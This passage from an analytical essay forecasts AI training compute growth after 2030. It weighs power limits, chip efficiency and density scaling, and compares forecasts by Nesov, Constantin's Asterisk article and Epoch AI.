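The next table starts from a training cluster that draws 1 gigawatt in 2032 and gives its power demand in 2040. For comparison, the Colossus 2 data centre draws slightly less than 1 gigawatt in 2026.

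| Case without process gains | Growth in compute | Power if efficiency rises 1.22× a year (GW) | Power if efficiency stays flat (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast chip growth, speed 1.29× a year | 500× | 100 | 500 |
| Fast chip growth, speed 1.16× a year | 220× | 45 | 220 |
| Slow chip growth, speed 1.29× a year | 32× | 6.5 | 32 |
| Slow chip growth, speed 1.16× a year | 14× | 2.9 | 14 |

A cluster of 3 to 7 gigawatts is large but conceivable, since Epoch AI counted about 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. A 100-gigawatt cluster would need as much power as a hundred sites the size of Colossus 2. The slow row's projection could therefore be met with continued efficiency gains, but the fast row's projection runs into power limits even with those gains.

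If efficiency stayed flat, the faster chips would also be impractical. A Rubin package draws up to 2,300 watts. At the same efficiency, a package 7.5 times as fast would draw about 17,000 watts, and one 3.4 times as fast about 7,700. Removing that much heat from one package would be very difficult, so a developer without better efficiency would probably end up near the figures in the "no growth" column.

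Efficiency may already be improving more slowly. Rubin is no more efficient than the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic, and its gain of about 1.3× a year in FP8 came mostly from wider matrix circuits.

In 2020, IRDS forecast that the energy per switch would fall about 11% from one node to the next, for six nodes between 2020 and 2034. That is a 1.8-fold saving in 14 years, or 1.04× a year, compared with the 1.10× a year that Dally's figures imply for 2012 to 2024. If shrinking ended, the energy saving lost between 2032 and 2040 would be only about 1.4×, because most of the energy benefit had already faded.

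The density that stacking adds would be hard to use for the same reason. Two stacked layers of transistors have to shed their heat through nearly the same surface as one layer. IRDS calculated that a processor made in 2034 could run at 2.9 GHz if heat were no limit, but would average 0.8 GHz if it had to keep the same power density as earlier chips. AI chips tolerate slow clocks better than CPUs do, but if stacked transistors have to run at little more than a quarter of their possible speed, much of the added density would be wasted.

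### Published forecasts

Nesov published the most explicit forecast of compute growth after 2030. He starts from three generations of training systems. GPT-4 was trained in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, the largest models of 2024 were trained on about 100,000 H100s, and he expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. By his figures, total computing speed rises about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55× a year, of which 2.35× comes from spending and about 1.4× from price-performance, with some rounding.

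If spending kept growing at that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $770 billion out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. When spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance, 1.4× a year. On his numbers, training compute rises about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050. In the discussion he allowed for long-run spending growth of about 1.1× a year, which moved the 2050 date up to around 2045.

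That forecast assumes that price-performance keeps improving at its historical rate, so it already includes any gains from denser processes. The commenter who estimated silicon supply expected speed per square millimetre to grow 1.2× a year, which combines with 1.3× annual growth in silicon to give 1.56× a year. He attributed most of the past growth in speed per square millimetre to density, and only about 1.1× a year to design. If density stopped growing while design kept improving at that rate, his forecast would fall to 1.43× a year, and the gain over eight years would fall from 35× to 17×.

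Constantin's article in Asterisk describes several scenarios that reach 2040. In one, chips stop improving by 2030, but a GPU's peak speed still rises a hundredfold between 2022 and 2030, or about 1.8× a year. That has turned out to be too fast, since Nvidia's 16-bit speed per package rose about fourfold from the H100 to Rubin, or 1.4× a year. In a more optimistic scenario, three-dimensional designs keep Moore's law going until 2040 and speed rises by five orders of magnitude. But the article gives endpoints of nearly a trillion FLOP/s and hundreds of exaflops, which are about eight orders of magnitude apart, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

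The article's most pessimistic forecast concerns memory, whose bandwidth had grown only 30-fold in 20 years while computing speed had grown 90,000-fold. Constantin argued that if developers accept spending at most twice as long moving data, training compute can grow at most 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which would delay a model on the scale of "GPT-5" until 2040. Developers exceeded the 2040 limit within about two years. Nesov puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the largest models of 2024 at about 3 × 10²⁶, a 15-fold increase. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4.

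The bound failed mainly because it treated a cluster's memory as one shared device. Each accelerator has its own memory, so a developer who buys ten times as many chips also gets ten times the total bandwidth. Designers also raised each chip's bandwidth faster than Constantin expected, and a Rubin package reads its memory 5.7 times as fast as an H100. The Asterisk article did allow that training compute could grow by two to three orders of magnitude by 2030, and perhaps five by 2040, if the memory limit loosened by a factor of ten or more.

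If speed per chip grew only 1.16× a year, memory would become less of a problem, because memory bandwidth has grown about 1.19× a year and could keep up. Utilization might even rise a little. But this requires memory to keep improving after logic transistors stop shrinking. IRDS expected makers of DRAM, the memory used in HBM stacks, to reach their own scaling limits and stack memory cells vertically instead.

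The next table compares the forecasts over an eight-year period after 2030, assuming constant growth rates.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Growth per year | Growth over eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, flat spending | Price-performance grows 1.4× a year | 1.4× | 15× |
| Nesov, after the discussion | The same, with spending up 1.1× a year | 1.54× | 32× |
| Supply estimate from the same discussion | Silicon grows 1.3× a year, speed per area 1.2× | 1.56× | 35× |
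| Asterisk, memory limit | Bandwidth limits compute | 1.19× | 4× |
| Asterisk, looser memory limit | Peak speed limits compute | 1.6–2.0× | 40–250× |

The three forecasts from Nesov's post and its discussion fall between 15× and 35×, close to the 14× and 32× in the slow row without process gains. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Nesov's lower forecast has flat spending and improving processes, while the slow row has rising spending and no process gains, and flat spending happens to slow growth about as much as the lack of process gains does. With both flat spending and no process gains, growth would be slower than in either forecast. Dividing Nesov's 1.4× a year by the 1.10× to 1.21× a year that comes from the process leaves 1.16× to 1.28× a year, or 3× to 7× over eight years.

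Epoch AI instead bases its projected slowdown on how quickly investors can commit money. It assumes they raise spending in steps and wait for the returns from each step before paying for the next. Larger projects take longer to build, so their returns arrive later. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to this delay. If OpenAI's stock of computing hardware kept growing at its 2025 rate of 2.2× a year, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With the longer delays, it would reach that value around 2035. That is average growth of about 1.5× a year over the decade, with slower growth towards the end, which supports a rate for the 2030s below the 1.69× in the fast row.

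The size of the delay is uncertain. Epoch AI also describes it as eight months for each tenfold increase and says four months is plausible. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that size typically takes one to two years, but Meta's Hyperion site, at over 1.5 gigawatts, had an expected lead time of four to five years. The slowdown hadn't started by the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew 4.4-fold that year while performance per dollar rose about 1.8-fold, so its hardware spending must have grown roughly 2.4-fold, slightly faster than the trend that Epoch AI expected to slow.
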